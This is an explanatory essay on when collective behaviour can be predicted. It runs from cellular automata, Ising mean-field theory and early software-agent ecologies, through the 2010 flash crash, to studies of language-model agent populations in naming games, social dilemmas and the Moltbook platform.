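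Some of the discarded information had no lasting effect. In Rule 146, some pairs of six-cell blocks lead to the same behaviour after a few steps, so merging them loses nothing important, but this only reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62. The simplification to Rule 128 discards much more. Changing one cell in a block that isn't solid black can permanently alter the original pattern over an ever wider area, while the simplified row stays the same.

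The forecast is easy partly because it leaves so much out. If a coin toss decides whether each cell starts black, one block in eight starts solid black. After three steps the share is one in 512, and after six it is one in 32,768. The simplified forecast correctly predicts that almost no solid blocks will soon be left, but it omits the detailed pattern that continues among the individual cells.

The results for Rule 110, the one elementary rule they knew to be irreducible, are weaker still. They could reduce the number of block types, for example by removing 1,131 of the 4,096 blocks of 12 cells. But the only simple elementary rule they reached from Rule 110 was Rule 0, which turns every cell white. They got there by counting a block as black only if it read 01010, a pattern that Rule 110 can never produce, and Rule 0 then predicts only that this pattern won't appear. They admit that this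 is trivial, so *Prediction* (2010) goes too far in saying that their method makes Rule 110 relatively simple and predictable.

Coarse-graining is more useful if it keeps information people want. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in one lane, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The three states of the resulting automaton correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. It no longer shows which of the two cells a car is in, but few drivers would need to know that.

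### Why prediction often works

Simon's account of hierarchy explains why some systems can be described well at a coarse level. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose rooms contain cubicles. The outside walls let no heat through, the walls between rooms let through a little, and the partitions between cubicles let through a lot. Temperatures soon even out within each room but take much longer to even out between rooms.

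Suppose one room has two cubicles at 30 and 20 degrees, and another has two at 20 and 10. If heat passes between neighbouring cubicles a hundred times as easily within a room as between the rooms, then after a few hours each room could be almost uniform, one at nearly 25 degrees and the other at nearly 15. The rooms would take days to approach 20. A forecast for tomorrow therefore needs only the two room averages, not all four temperatures. Simon concluded that the parts of such a system behave almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends only on the overall state of the others.

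A gas is different, because every collision sends a molecule off in a new direction. In *How Are the Sciences of Complex Systems Possible?*, Strevens (2005) asks how science can handle systems whose parts strongly affect one another even in the short run. The usual method is to assign probabilities to what each part will do and then combine them. This requires, roughly, that a part's probabilities depend only on large-scale conditions, and that knowing what happens to one part helps little in predicting what happens to another. The method works extremely well in statistical physics and population genetics, even though strong interactions seem to violate these requirements.

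Strevens's explanation is that the interactions themselves can leave the details with little effect on the overall result. A roulette wheel shows the basic idea. As the spin gets slightly faster, the result changes from red to black and back again, so almost any smooth spread of speeds gives close to the same proportion of reds, and the casino can predict that proportion without knowing how hard the croupier spins the wheel.

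*Probability and ecological complexity* (2005) applies the puzzle to hares. Ecologists can write equations for the size of a hare population, even though it depends on the weather, the health of predators, road traffic and the location of each hare. The number of foxes affects a hare's chance of being alive today, but where the hare was a month ago may have almost no effect, because it has run around so much since then.

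This argument depends on the hares' fates being nearly independent. If each of 10,000 hares has a 10 per cent chance of dying in a given month, about 1,000 die, with a standard deviation of 30. If they live in groups of 100 that survive or die together, the average is still 1,000 but the standard deviation is 300. Deaths from chance encounters with foxes may average out across the population, but deaths from a contagious disease don't, because one hare's infection makes others more likely.

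Another reason for success is *universality*, in which systems with very different parts behave alike on a large scale. The particles on a hexagonal grid that Goldenfeld and Kadanoff described move like a fluid, although no real fluid has molecules on a grid. They explain that this large-scale behavior depends almost entirely on three features the particles share with real fluids: particles affect only those nearby, their number and total momentum don't change, and no direction is special.

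Kadanoff describes a practical prediction that came from universality. Johannes van der Waals proposed an equation for fluids in 1873. If one measures pressure, density and temperature relative to their values at the critical point, where the difference between liquid and vapour vanishes, the same equation describes most simple fluids fairly well. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used it to extrapolate the properties of very cold helium from those of warmer helium, which gave him enough information to design the first apparatus that liquefied it.

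Goldenfeld and Kadanoff advise choosing a level of description that suits the question: "Don't model bulldozers with quarks." They criticize protein simulations that follow every small part of the molecule, because the computer spends most of its time on small groups of atoms wiggling back and forth, and the simulation ends before anything biologically important happens. But they warn that biology and economics may not separate so neatly into levels. In Granovetter's crowd, replacing one person stopped the riot, so a description that leaves out individuals would miss the most important fact.

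### Replacing neighbours with an average

The mean-field approximation is one way to model a system without tracking each individual. It works well for some Ising magnets and badly for others, and comparing it with exact solutions shows where it fails.

In statistical physics, the probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a spin's neighbours add up to S, its energy is −JS when it points up and +JS when it points down. Its average value is therefore

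(e^(JS/kT) − e^(−JS/kT)) / (e^(JS/kT) + e^(−JS/kT)) = tanh(JS/kT)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In a real magnet S fluctuates, but the approximation replaces it with its average. If each spin has z neighbours with average value m, then S becomes zm. All the spins are alike, so the spin's own average must also be m:

m = tanh(Jzm/kT)

The equation always has the solution m = 0, with half the spins up and half down. For small x, tanh x is close to x, so the right-hand side is about (Jz/kT) × m when m is small. A small imbalance therefore dies away if kT is above Jz, but grows if kT is below Jz, until the magnet is mostly up or mostly down. The predicted transition is at kT = Jz.

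On a square lattice, z is 4. At kT = 3J, starting with m = 0.1 gives 0.13, then 0.17, and repeating the calculation leads to 0.78. This means that 89 per cent of the spins point the same way. But in 1944 Lars Onsager solved this case exactly, and the true transition is at

kT = 2J / ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.27J

So at kT = 3J an infinite magnet has no overall magnetization. The approximation is more accurate further below the transition. At kT = 2J it puts 98 per cent of the spins in the majority, against 96 per cent in the exact solution, and at kT = J the two figures are practically identical.

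On a chain, each spin has two neighbours, and the predicted transition is at 2J. The exact solution has no transition at any temperature above absolute zero. Kadanoff calls mean-field theory "entirely wrong" here. Anyone who flips all the spins to the right of some point creates just one disagreeing pair, at a cost of 2J, and there are N − 1 places to do it in a chain of N spins. *Magnetic Systems*, a textbook chapter by Gould and Tobochnik, gives the change in free energy, the quantity that a system at a fixed temperature tends to minimize:

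ΔF = 2J − kT ln(N − 1)

In a long enough chain this is negative, so breaks appear and split the chain into stretches that point up and stretches that point down. At kT = J/2, only about one neighbouring pair in 56 disagrees, yet half of a long chain points up and half points down. On a square lattice, a region that points the other way needs a boundary all round it, and the energy of that boundary increases as the region grows.

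The result also depends on the chain's length. At kT = J/10, the expression becomes negative only once the chain has almost 500 million spins, so a chain of a million would nearly always be fully aligned, even though the infinite chain is not.

The error comes from ignoring a spin's effect on its own neighbours. A spin that is up makes its neighbours more likely to be up. The approximation treats their average as independent of that spin, so it overestimates how strongly the spins in the magnet stay aligned. The physicist Hans Bethe's method treats a spin and its neighbours exactly and uses an average only for the spins beyond them. Wysin and Kaplan compare the two methods. The temperatures below are values of kT/J at the transition.

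| Lattice | Neighbours | Mean-field | Bethe's method | Exact or best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | No transition | No transition |
| Square | 4 | 4 | 2.89 | 2.27 |
| Diamond | 4 | 4 | 2.89 | 2.70 |
| Triangular | 6 | 6 | 4.93 | 3.64 |
| Simple cubic | 6 | 6 | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Face-centred cubic | 12 | 12 | 10.97 | 9.79 |

Bethe's small change removes all of the error for the chain and about two-thirds of it for the square lattice. Mean-field theory is also more accurate when each spin has more neighbours, because fluctuations matter less in an average over more spins. Its estimate of the critical temperature is 76 per cent too high for the square lattice, where each spin has four neighbours, but only 23 per cent too high for the face-centred cubic lattice, where each has twelve.

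The square and diamond lattices both have four neighbours per spin, but their transitions are at different temperatures, so no formula that uses only the number of neighbours can predict both temperatures. The transition temperature also depends on the wider pattern of connections, which determines how many separate routes join distant spins and how easily the rest of the magnet can repair a local break.

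Even when the true transition temperature is known, the mean-field approximation can be misleading about how quickly the change happens. One per cent below its own predicted transition, the mean-field equation gives a magnetization of 0.17, while the exact value one per cent below the true transition on the square lattice is 0.69. The real model therefore loses its order much more abruptly than the approximation suggests, and with less warning. This matters for groups of language-model agents too, because researchers have applied both mean-field theory and Ising-type models of opinion to them.

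### One history, many histories and tipping points

A forecaster may want to know what one particular system will do (a single history), how often each outcome would occur over many runs (a distribution of outcomes), or the value of a condition at which a small further change moves the whole system to a different outcome (a tipping point). Knowing one of these doesn't always help with the others.

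Suppose an Ising magnet on a large square lattice cools slowly from kT = 3J to 2J, with no outside field. Onsager's solution gives the tipping point, kT = 2.27J. The rules are the same for up and down, so over many runs about half of the magnets that settle in one direction will point up. But to predict which way a particular magnet will point, we would have to know every random flip along the way, or any stray field that favoured one direction.

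An experimenter who recorded only the average over many runs would miss the transition, because the average is zero both above and below it. Below the transition, the magnets that point up cancel those that point down, and above it no magnet has a direction. The distribution does change, with one peak above the transition and two below it.

Distributions are often easier to predict than single histories, as with Weaver's billiard balls. Irreducibility is mainly a problem for predicting single histories, but averages can also be unpredictable, as in the lattices of Gu and colleagues.

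The location of a tipping point can also depend on the system's past. *Magnetic Systems* describes a simulation of a magnet at kT = 1.8J in a field that first held the spins up, then gradually weakened and reversed. In equilibrium, the magnet should flip as soon as the field passes zero. In the simulation, the magnetization fell to zero only after the reversed field had reached about a quarter of J. A magnet that started out pointing down would also flip late as the field changed from down to up. So for a range of fields, two magnets with the same rules, temperature and field can point opposite ways for a long time, and a forecaster has to know which way each one started to predict which way it will point.

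## What did earlier populations of software agents do?

In the late 1980s, a few computer scientists began to study groups of programs much as physicists study magnets. In 1988, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg, at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described what they called *computational ecologies*, in which many programs share a network of computers without a central controller. Each program chooses which computer to use, based on imperfect, outdated information.

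According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), resource use in a system of software agents may settle down, oscillate or become chaotic. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed in 1989 that simulations of the individual programs agreed with an equation for the whole population.

### Programs that act on old news

Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, restate the model. Suppose the programs choose between two computers, and f is the fraction that use the first one. Then

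df/dt = −α [f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))]

where α is the rate at which programs reconsider their choice and τ is the age of their information. The function ρ gives the probability that a program prefers the first computer when it reconsiders:

ρ = ½ [1 + erf((G₁ − G₂) / 2σ)]

Here G₁ and G₂ are the payoffs from the two computers, σ is the typical size of the programs' errors in judging a payoff, and erf is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The programs that reconsider split evenly between the computers if the payoffs are equal, and nearly all choose the one with the higher payoff if the payoffs differ by much more than σ.

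This is a mean-field model, because each program responds only to the overall fraction. It fits these programs better than it fits a magnet on a square lattice, where each spin responds to its four nearest neighbours.

In Youssefmir and Huberman's numerical case, G₁ = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² and G₂ = 7 − 3(1 − f). The first computer becomes more useful as others join, until about two-thirds of the programs are on it and crowding outweighs the benefit. With α = 1, the average time between a program's choices is one unit. With σ = 0.25, the equation gives these responses:

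| Reported share on the first computer | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choosers who pick it | 97% | 91% | 70% | 27% | 2% |

The system is in balance when 70 per cent of the programs are on the first computer. With fresh information it returns to that balance by itself, because if 80 per cent are on the first computer, most of the programs that reconsider will leave. With old information, programs keep leaving long after the first computer has stopped being crowded. If the delay is 5 time units, over 99 per cent of the programs have reconsidered at least once before news of the first departures arrives.

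The equation also gives the tipping point. Near the balance, each extra percentage point in the reported share lowers the share of choosers who pick the first computer by about 3.41 points. If x is the distance from balance, then approximately

dx/dt = −x(t) − 3.41 x(t − τ)

Small swings neither grow nor shrink when

τ = arccos(−1/3.41) / √(3.41² − 1) ≈ 0.57

So the system settles if the delay is 0.5 but not if it is 0.6, although every program follows the same rule in both cases. Testing one program thoroughly would reveal ρ, but predicting what the population would do also requires knowing how old the information was.

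Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1990), which rewards effective strategies so that more programs adopt them and a nearly uniform population becomes diverse. Youssefmir and Huberman illustrate it with 100 strategies that use information of different ages, from 5 to 45 units. At first, 99 per cent of the programs use information that is 5 units old, and the system is chaotic. From time to time each program picks a new strategy, and its probability of picking a given strategy equals the share of the total payoff that the strategy's users are earning. As programs switch strategies in this way, the swings die away.

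Every delay in that range is far above 0.57, so the system would be unstable if all the programs had the same delay. The mixture probably works because programs with information of different ages make different mistakes at any moment, which partly cancel.

Youssefmir and Huberman found a flaw in the remedy when they simulated 5,000 separate programs. The system settled, but sudden bursts of instability kept interrupting the calm. Many different mixtures of strategies are stable, and nothing keeps a calm system at any particular one. The mixture drifts at random until it becomes unstable, and a burst follows until the rewards stabilize the system again. When programs switched strategies less often, the bursts were rarer but lasted longer. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence that such a population will stay calm, because its mixture of strategies may still be changing.

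### A bar that everyone wants to predict

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994), Arthur designed a problem in which the agents try to forecast each other. Each week, 100 people decide, without consulting each other, whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. Their only information is the attendance in past weeks.

Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Someone who expects the same as last week predicts 35 and goes, while someone who expects a repeat of five weeks ago predicts 76 and stays at home. Both methods are reasonable, but if everyone used the first, all 100 would go, and if everyone used the second, the bar would be empty. If everyone believes and acts on the same prediction, their actions make it wrong.

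A forecast of probabilities can stay accurate even when everyone shares it. If each person has a 60 per cent chance of going, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, and nobody has much reason to behave differently. Arthur's agents, however, used forecasting rules instead of randomizing. He gave each agent a handful of rules drawn from several dozen types, and the agent acted on whichever had been most accurate so far.

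Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 60 per cent of the rules in use predicted attendance below 60 and the rest predicted attendance above it, although individual agents kept changing rules. To explain this, Arthur supposes that 70 per cent of the rules in use predict attendance above 60 for a while. Only 30 people then come, which improves the record of rules that predict about 30, so more agents adopt those rules and attendance rises. He admits that this argument is hard to make mathematically exact.

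An outsider could therefore predict the average from the size of the bar, with hardly any knowledge of the agents. This works only if the agents have varied rules. If all 100 had the same set, they would pick the same best rule from the same record and make the same choice, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week. Arthur points out that if every rule predicted fewer than 60, everyone would always go.

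He anticipated the objection that his agents had only fixed, "clunky" rules, and said he would be surprised if more intelligent agents changed the results qualitatively. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), the 20 language-model agents in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) kept attendance slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Price wars

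In 1998, Jeffrey Kephart, James Hanson and Jakka Sairamesh published simulations of software agents that acted as brokers, buying news articles and reselling them to consumers. Each broker chose which categories to offer and what to charge, whereas Arthur's agents could only go or stay. The brokers tended to specialize without anyone telling them to, which was mostly good for consumers. They also fell into cyclical price wars.

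A smaller example shows how such a cycle works. Two sellers offer an item that costs each of them 2 to supply, and 100 buyers will pay up to 10 for it. Eighty of the buyers choose the cheaper seller, and the other 20 are loyal customers, ten for each seller. If the rival charges 9, a seller that charges a cent less gets 90 customers and a profit of about 630. The sellers keep undercutting each other until the price reaches about 2.89. At that point, undercutting earns only about 80, which a seller could also earn by charging its ten loyal customers 10 each. One seller therefore raises its price to 10, the other follows with 9.99, and the cycle starts again.

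Kephart and Brooks, in *Pricing information bundles in a dynamic environment*, explain when price wars occur using the *profit landscape*, a seller's profit at each price it could charge. In the example above, the landscape has one peak just below the rival's price and another at 10. The first peak gets lower as the rival's price falls, and the seller jumps to 10 when the second peak becomes the higher one.

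One study compared five pricing strategies, ranging from some that needed perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power to others that needed very little of either. All five led to stable prices when buyers cared mainly about quality, but most led to large, cyclical price wars when buyers cared mainly about price. The same seller can therefore be part of a stable or an unstable market, and testing it without its buyers wouldn't reveal which.

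In the 1998 simulations, consumers were often worse off during the price war than before it, despite the lower prices. If consumers slightly preferred one category of article, every broker cut its price to win that category, and articles in the other categories became hard to find.

### Working backwards from the result

Huberman, Arthur and Kephart all started with rules for the agents and asked what the group would do. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, started with a measure of how well the whole system performs, which they call the *world utility*, and asked what reward each agent should get. They considered agents with little or no central control that learn by *reinforcement learning*, which means adjusting their behaviour to get more reward. They suggested applications such as air traffic, power grids and groups of satellites.

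A group of programs can do badly when each learns to maximize its own payoff. Suppose 100 programs can use a shared server, which is worth 100 − x to each user when x programs use it. A program that doesn't use the server gets 20 elsewhere. Programs will join until about 80 are using the server and it is also worth only 20 to each of them. The total payoff is then 2,000, the same as if no program used the server. The highest possible total is 3,600, with 40 users. This is a *tragedy of the commons*, in which individual gain lowers the collective result.

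Rewarding each program for the difference its choice makes to the total would solve this case. A program that joins when 30 others are on the server gets 69 and reduces the reward of each of the others by one, so it adds 69 − 30 = 39. It joins, because staying away would add only 20. With 40 others on the server, joining would add 59 − 40 = 19, so it stays away. But someone has to calculate these differences, which requires knowing what would have happened if the program had chosen otherwise. This is easy for a server with a known formula.

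Wolpert and Tumer report early successes on artificial problems, including variants of El Farol and routing data packets. They saw the approach as a way to avoid modelling the whole system in detail, which they considered laborious and fragile. That may work where designers choose every agent's reward, but it helps much less when the agents have different owners, as in a stock market.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

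During the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m., buy orders for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was completed.

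This rule is harmless if volume reflects what other people want to trade, but part of the volume came from traders reselling the program's own contracts. If each contract changed hands five times within a minute of its sale, every 100 contracts sold would add 500 to volume, and the program would sell another 45 in the next minute in response. If each changed hands twelve times, the program would sell another 108, and its sales would keep growing even without any other trading.

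The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose computers trade very quickly and rarely hold much for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts over the same period, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.

Then the high-frequency traders began to pass the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 per cent. By 2:45:28, orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, and the exchange's safety system stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

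The selling program kept running until about 2:51, with its rule unchanged. It sold about 35,000 contracts while the price was falling and the rest mostly while the price was rising, after buyers had returned.

Trading in individual shares was still disrupted. Many trading firms had systems that paused automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could investigate. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together the pauses removed many of the buyers while sell orders kept arriving. Some shares traded for one cent and others for $100,000, because the only remaining offers were at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The five-second halt worked better because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

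### What started it?

According to the official report, the large sale triggered the crash in an already fragile market. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined more closely whether the high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. They had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, by more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour on the first three days.

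These 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Combined with the slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000, less than a tenth of the sale. The second-by-second relationship between price changes and the high-frequency traders' holdings was statistically the same during the crash as on the days before.

So three ordinary days were enough to show how these traders would behave on the day of the crash, including roughly how much they would buy before they stopped. Knowing their limit would have warned an observer that they couldn't absorb 75,000 contracts by themselves, but it wouldn't have been enough to predict the crash. In an earlier sale, the same company had used methods that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. A forecaster also needed to know how fast the new program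 would sell and how few buyers there would be that afternoon.

In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Others dispute the sale's role. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the selling program never sent orders that would execute immediately against waiting buyers, which would make it a less likely trigger. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which do execute immediately. They suggested that the trading link between E-minis and a fund that follows the same index may have broken down. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found abnormal trading patterns hours before the crash, which supports the view that the market was already fragile.

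In 2015, US authorities also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini market, including on that day. Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, had said in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The evidence best fits Chilton's view, since a similar sale on another day did not cause a crash.

### Rules that stay fixed

Some of these results would also hold for agents that reason in language. If they all believed and acted on the same attendance forecast, Arthur's bar would still be empty or overcrowded, however good their reasoning. An intermediary that can hold only 4,000 contracts still can't absorb 75,000. Old information can still cause swings if agents respond to it strongly, although agents that knew it was old might respond less.

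The price wars depend more on simple rules. In the two-seller example, each seller assumes that its rival's price won't change. Sellers that expected retaliation could both keep charging 10 and earn 400 each, which would end the war at the buyers' expense. *Improving Learning Performance by Applying Economic Knowledge* describes earlier work on learning rules that avoid price wars. Similarly, a language-model agent with the mutual fund's order might have noticed the falling price and stopped, or it might have read alarming news and sold faster.

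Arthur's steady average and Hogg and Huberman's remedy both depend on agents that differ from one another. Copies of one language model might not differ enough, even if each reasons better than Arthur's agents did.

The forecasts are also harder to transfer to language-model agents. The computational-ecology equation works because ρ stays the same over time, whereas a language-model agent's response can change with the wording of a message or the contents of its memory. An engineer can read a rule such as "sell 9 per cent of the last minute's volume" from a program's code, but has to find a language-model agent's rule by putting the agent in many situations and counting its responses.

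## Do groups of language-model agents behave differently from single agents?

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, counted agents' responses in this way and also let the agents interact in groups. Single agents chose each of two names about equally often, but for some models every group settled on the same name. The paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025 and soon drew the objection that the agents had merely recognised a familiar game.

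### Agreeing on a name

The experiment is a *naming game*. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name, usually a single letter, from the same short list without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. Each agent's prompt contains these rules and a record of its last five interactions, including what both players chose. The prompt describes a two-player game and never mentions a group, and nothing rewards agreement across the whole population.

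In the standard setup, a group of 24 agents chose from ten letters. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. Groups of every model settled on a single letter, and all except those of the oldest Llama did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents agreed about as quickly.

Populations of agents that follow a simple rule, without a language model, also end up agreeing on one word. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) describes the classical naming game, in which a speaker says a word from its list. If the listener knows the word, both agents delete all their other words. Otherwise, the listener adds the word to its own list. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that a model of this kind closely matched their language-model agents' progress towards agreement.

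Unlike agents in the classical model, some of the language models preferred one name to another. To test for such preferences, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked single agents with empty memories to choose between Q and M, 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each of the other models. They then ran 40 groups of each model with the same two names. The last two columns of the table below come from a further experiment with *committed* agents, which always used the name the group had not settled on.

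| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

No single-agent result differs from an even split by more than chance could explain. Individually, Llama 3 agents chose M slightly less often than Q, yet all 40 of their groups settled on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this *collective bias*.

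They report it for all four models, but the evidence for Claude is weak. Claude groups split 26 to 14, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The choice of names matters too. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, 24 of 40 settled on F, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

### Where the bias was hiding

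Llama 3.1's responses show how a group can develop a preference that its members don't seem to have. An agent repeated a successful name 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switched to its partner's name 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Agents still chose the name M about half the time (48.7 per cent) in their second interaction, but 56.3 per cent of the time by their third.

Most of the difference came from agents that had failed twice. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. An unbiased agent should choose Q equally often after the same history with the letters swapped, but Llama 3.1 did so only 45.1 per cent of the time. Once M is slightly more common, agents meet it more often, succeed with it more often and repeat it, so a modest lean towards M grows until all the agents choose it.

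Each agent therefore had the bias, but a test with an empty memory couldn't reveal it because it appeared only in response to histories that other agents normally create. How well such responses can forecast a group's behavior is a separate question. In another case, where agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, the isolated test was enough, since single agents overwhelmingly chose A and so did the groups.

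In the experiment with committed agents, every ordinary agent started with only one name in its memory. A single committed agent among 48 could switch a Llama 3 group from Q to M, but it took 16 out of 24, a majority, to make a Llama 2 group abandon M. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. In similar experiments with people, overturning a convention took about 25 per cent committed members.

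These numbers don't rank the models precisely. The Llama 3 groups were larger, had shorter memories and ran only three times per test. For the other models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, and a smaller number of them might have succeeded with more time. The study's main weakness is that every group consisted of copies of one model, which met at random and discussed only arbitrary names.

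### Selfish and cooperative agents

No agent gains by disagreeing in the naming game, but in a *social dilemma* each member has a reason to act selfishly. Everyone does worse if they all do so than if they all cooperate. Suppose four agents each have one point, which they can keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each gets 2 points. If one agent keeps its point, it gets 2.5 and the others get 1.5. If everyone keeps theirs, each gets 1.

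*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this public goods game in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents. It also studied a game in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which agents harvest a shared resource that regrows. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents could see only how many others had cooperated.

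Willis and colleagues told Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to be either collective or selfish, using several synonyms for each. The model wrote a strategy in words and then translated it into code. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game. The agents in the games were these programs, which could respond to earlier rounds but couldn't talk or think of a new strategy. Using programs made groups of 256 feasible, but it also removed much of what distinguishes a language-model agent from older software.

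Willis and colleagues tested each strategy on its own against every possible sequence of choices by three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, Gemini's collective strategies contributed in only 39 per cent of these tests on average, compared with 67 or 68 per cent for the other two models. Yet Gemini's strategies were the most robust when each model's strategies played among themselves, so someone who saw only the averages from the individual tests would probably have avoided the most robust model. Gemini's groups did well even when every strategy was selfish, while GPT's groups with selfish majorities did almost as badly as the game allows.

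The averages are misleading partly because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with each round, so the last round accounts for three-quarters of the tests. Gemini's selfish strategies contributed more than the other models' in every round except the last. Many of the tested histories would also rarely occur in a real game.

No model did best in every setting. In the disaster game, Claude's groups did well when only about 40 per cent of strategies were collective, while GPT's needed about 45 per cent and Gemini's 50. In the resource game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever the share of collective strategies, but its groups of 64 achieved only half the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective.

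Willis and colleagues then added selection. They simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction, who played in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, every user compared payoffs with a random peer and was more likely to copy that peer's model and instruction if the peer had earned more. The table gives the results after about 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare ranges from zero, the worst possible total payoff, to 100 per cent, the best.

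| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Small groups probably protect cooperation because some of them, by chance, contain only cooperators, who then earn a lot, so others imitate them. If half of all users are collective, a random group of four has a 1 in 16 chance of being entirely collective. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 billion billion.

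The experiment shows that selection can favour settings that are bad for everyone, at least if users copy whoever earns the most. It doesn't show that language models become more selfish in larger groups, because part of the effect of group size comes from the rules of the game. An agent that contributes a point gets half of it back in a group of four but only about 0.03 points in a group of 64, so it loses nearly twice as much by contributing in the larger group. Simpler programs would face the same incentive.

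*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) objects more broadly to experiments of this kind, arguing that cooperation and defection only make sense for agents with something at stake, and that language-model agents have nothing to gain or lose. In the games without selection, the agents were indeed selfish only because they were instructed to be. Selection partly answers the objection because a strategy that earns too little eventually disappears, but the agent following it still has no reason to care.

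### Platforms full of agents

Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is much larger and less controlled than these experiments. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, drifted from their stated personas and objected when others broke a community's norms.

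Other studies found less evidence that Moltbook's agents form a society. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit, using Moltbook data up to the end of July. Moltbook's communities resembled one another more than Reddit's did, and its agents seldom replied to commenters on their posts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found a well-connected network with short paths between agents, but asked whether the posting is only a performance of social life.

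Observers can't easily infer from any of this how a group changes its members, because they can't see what the same agents would have posted without each other. They also often can't tell whether a person or an agent decided what to post. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. But *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A security leak also revealed that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that the platform then claimed.

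In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

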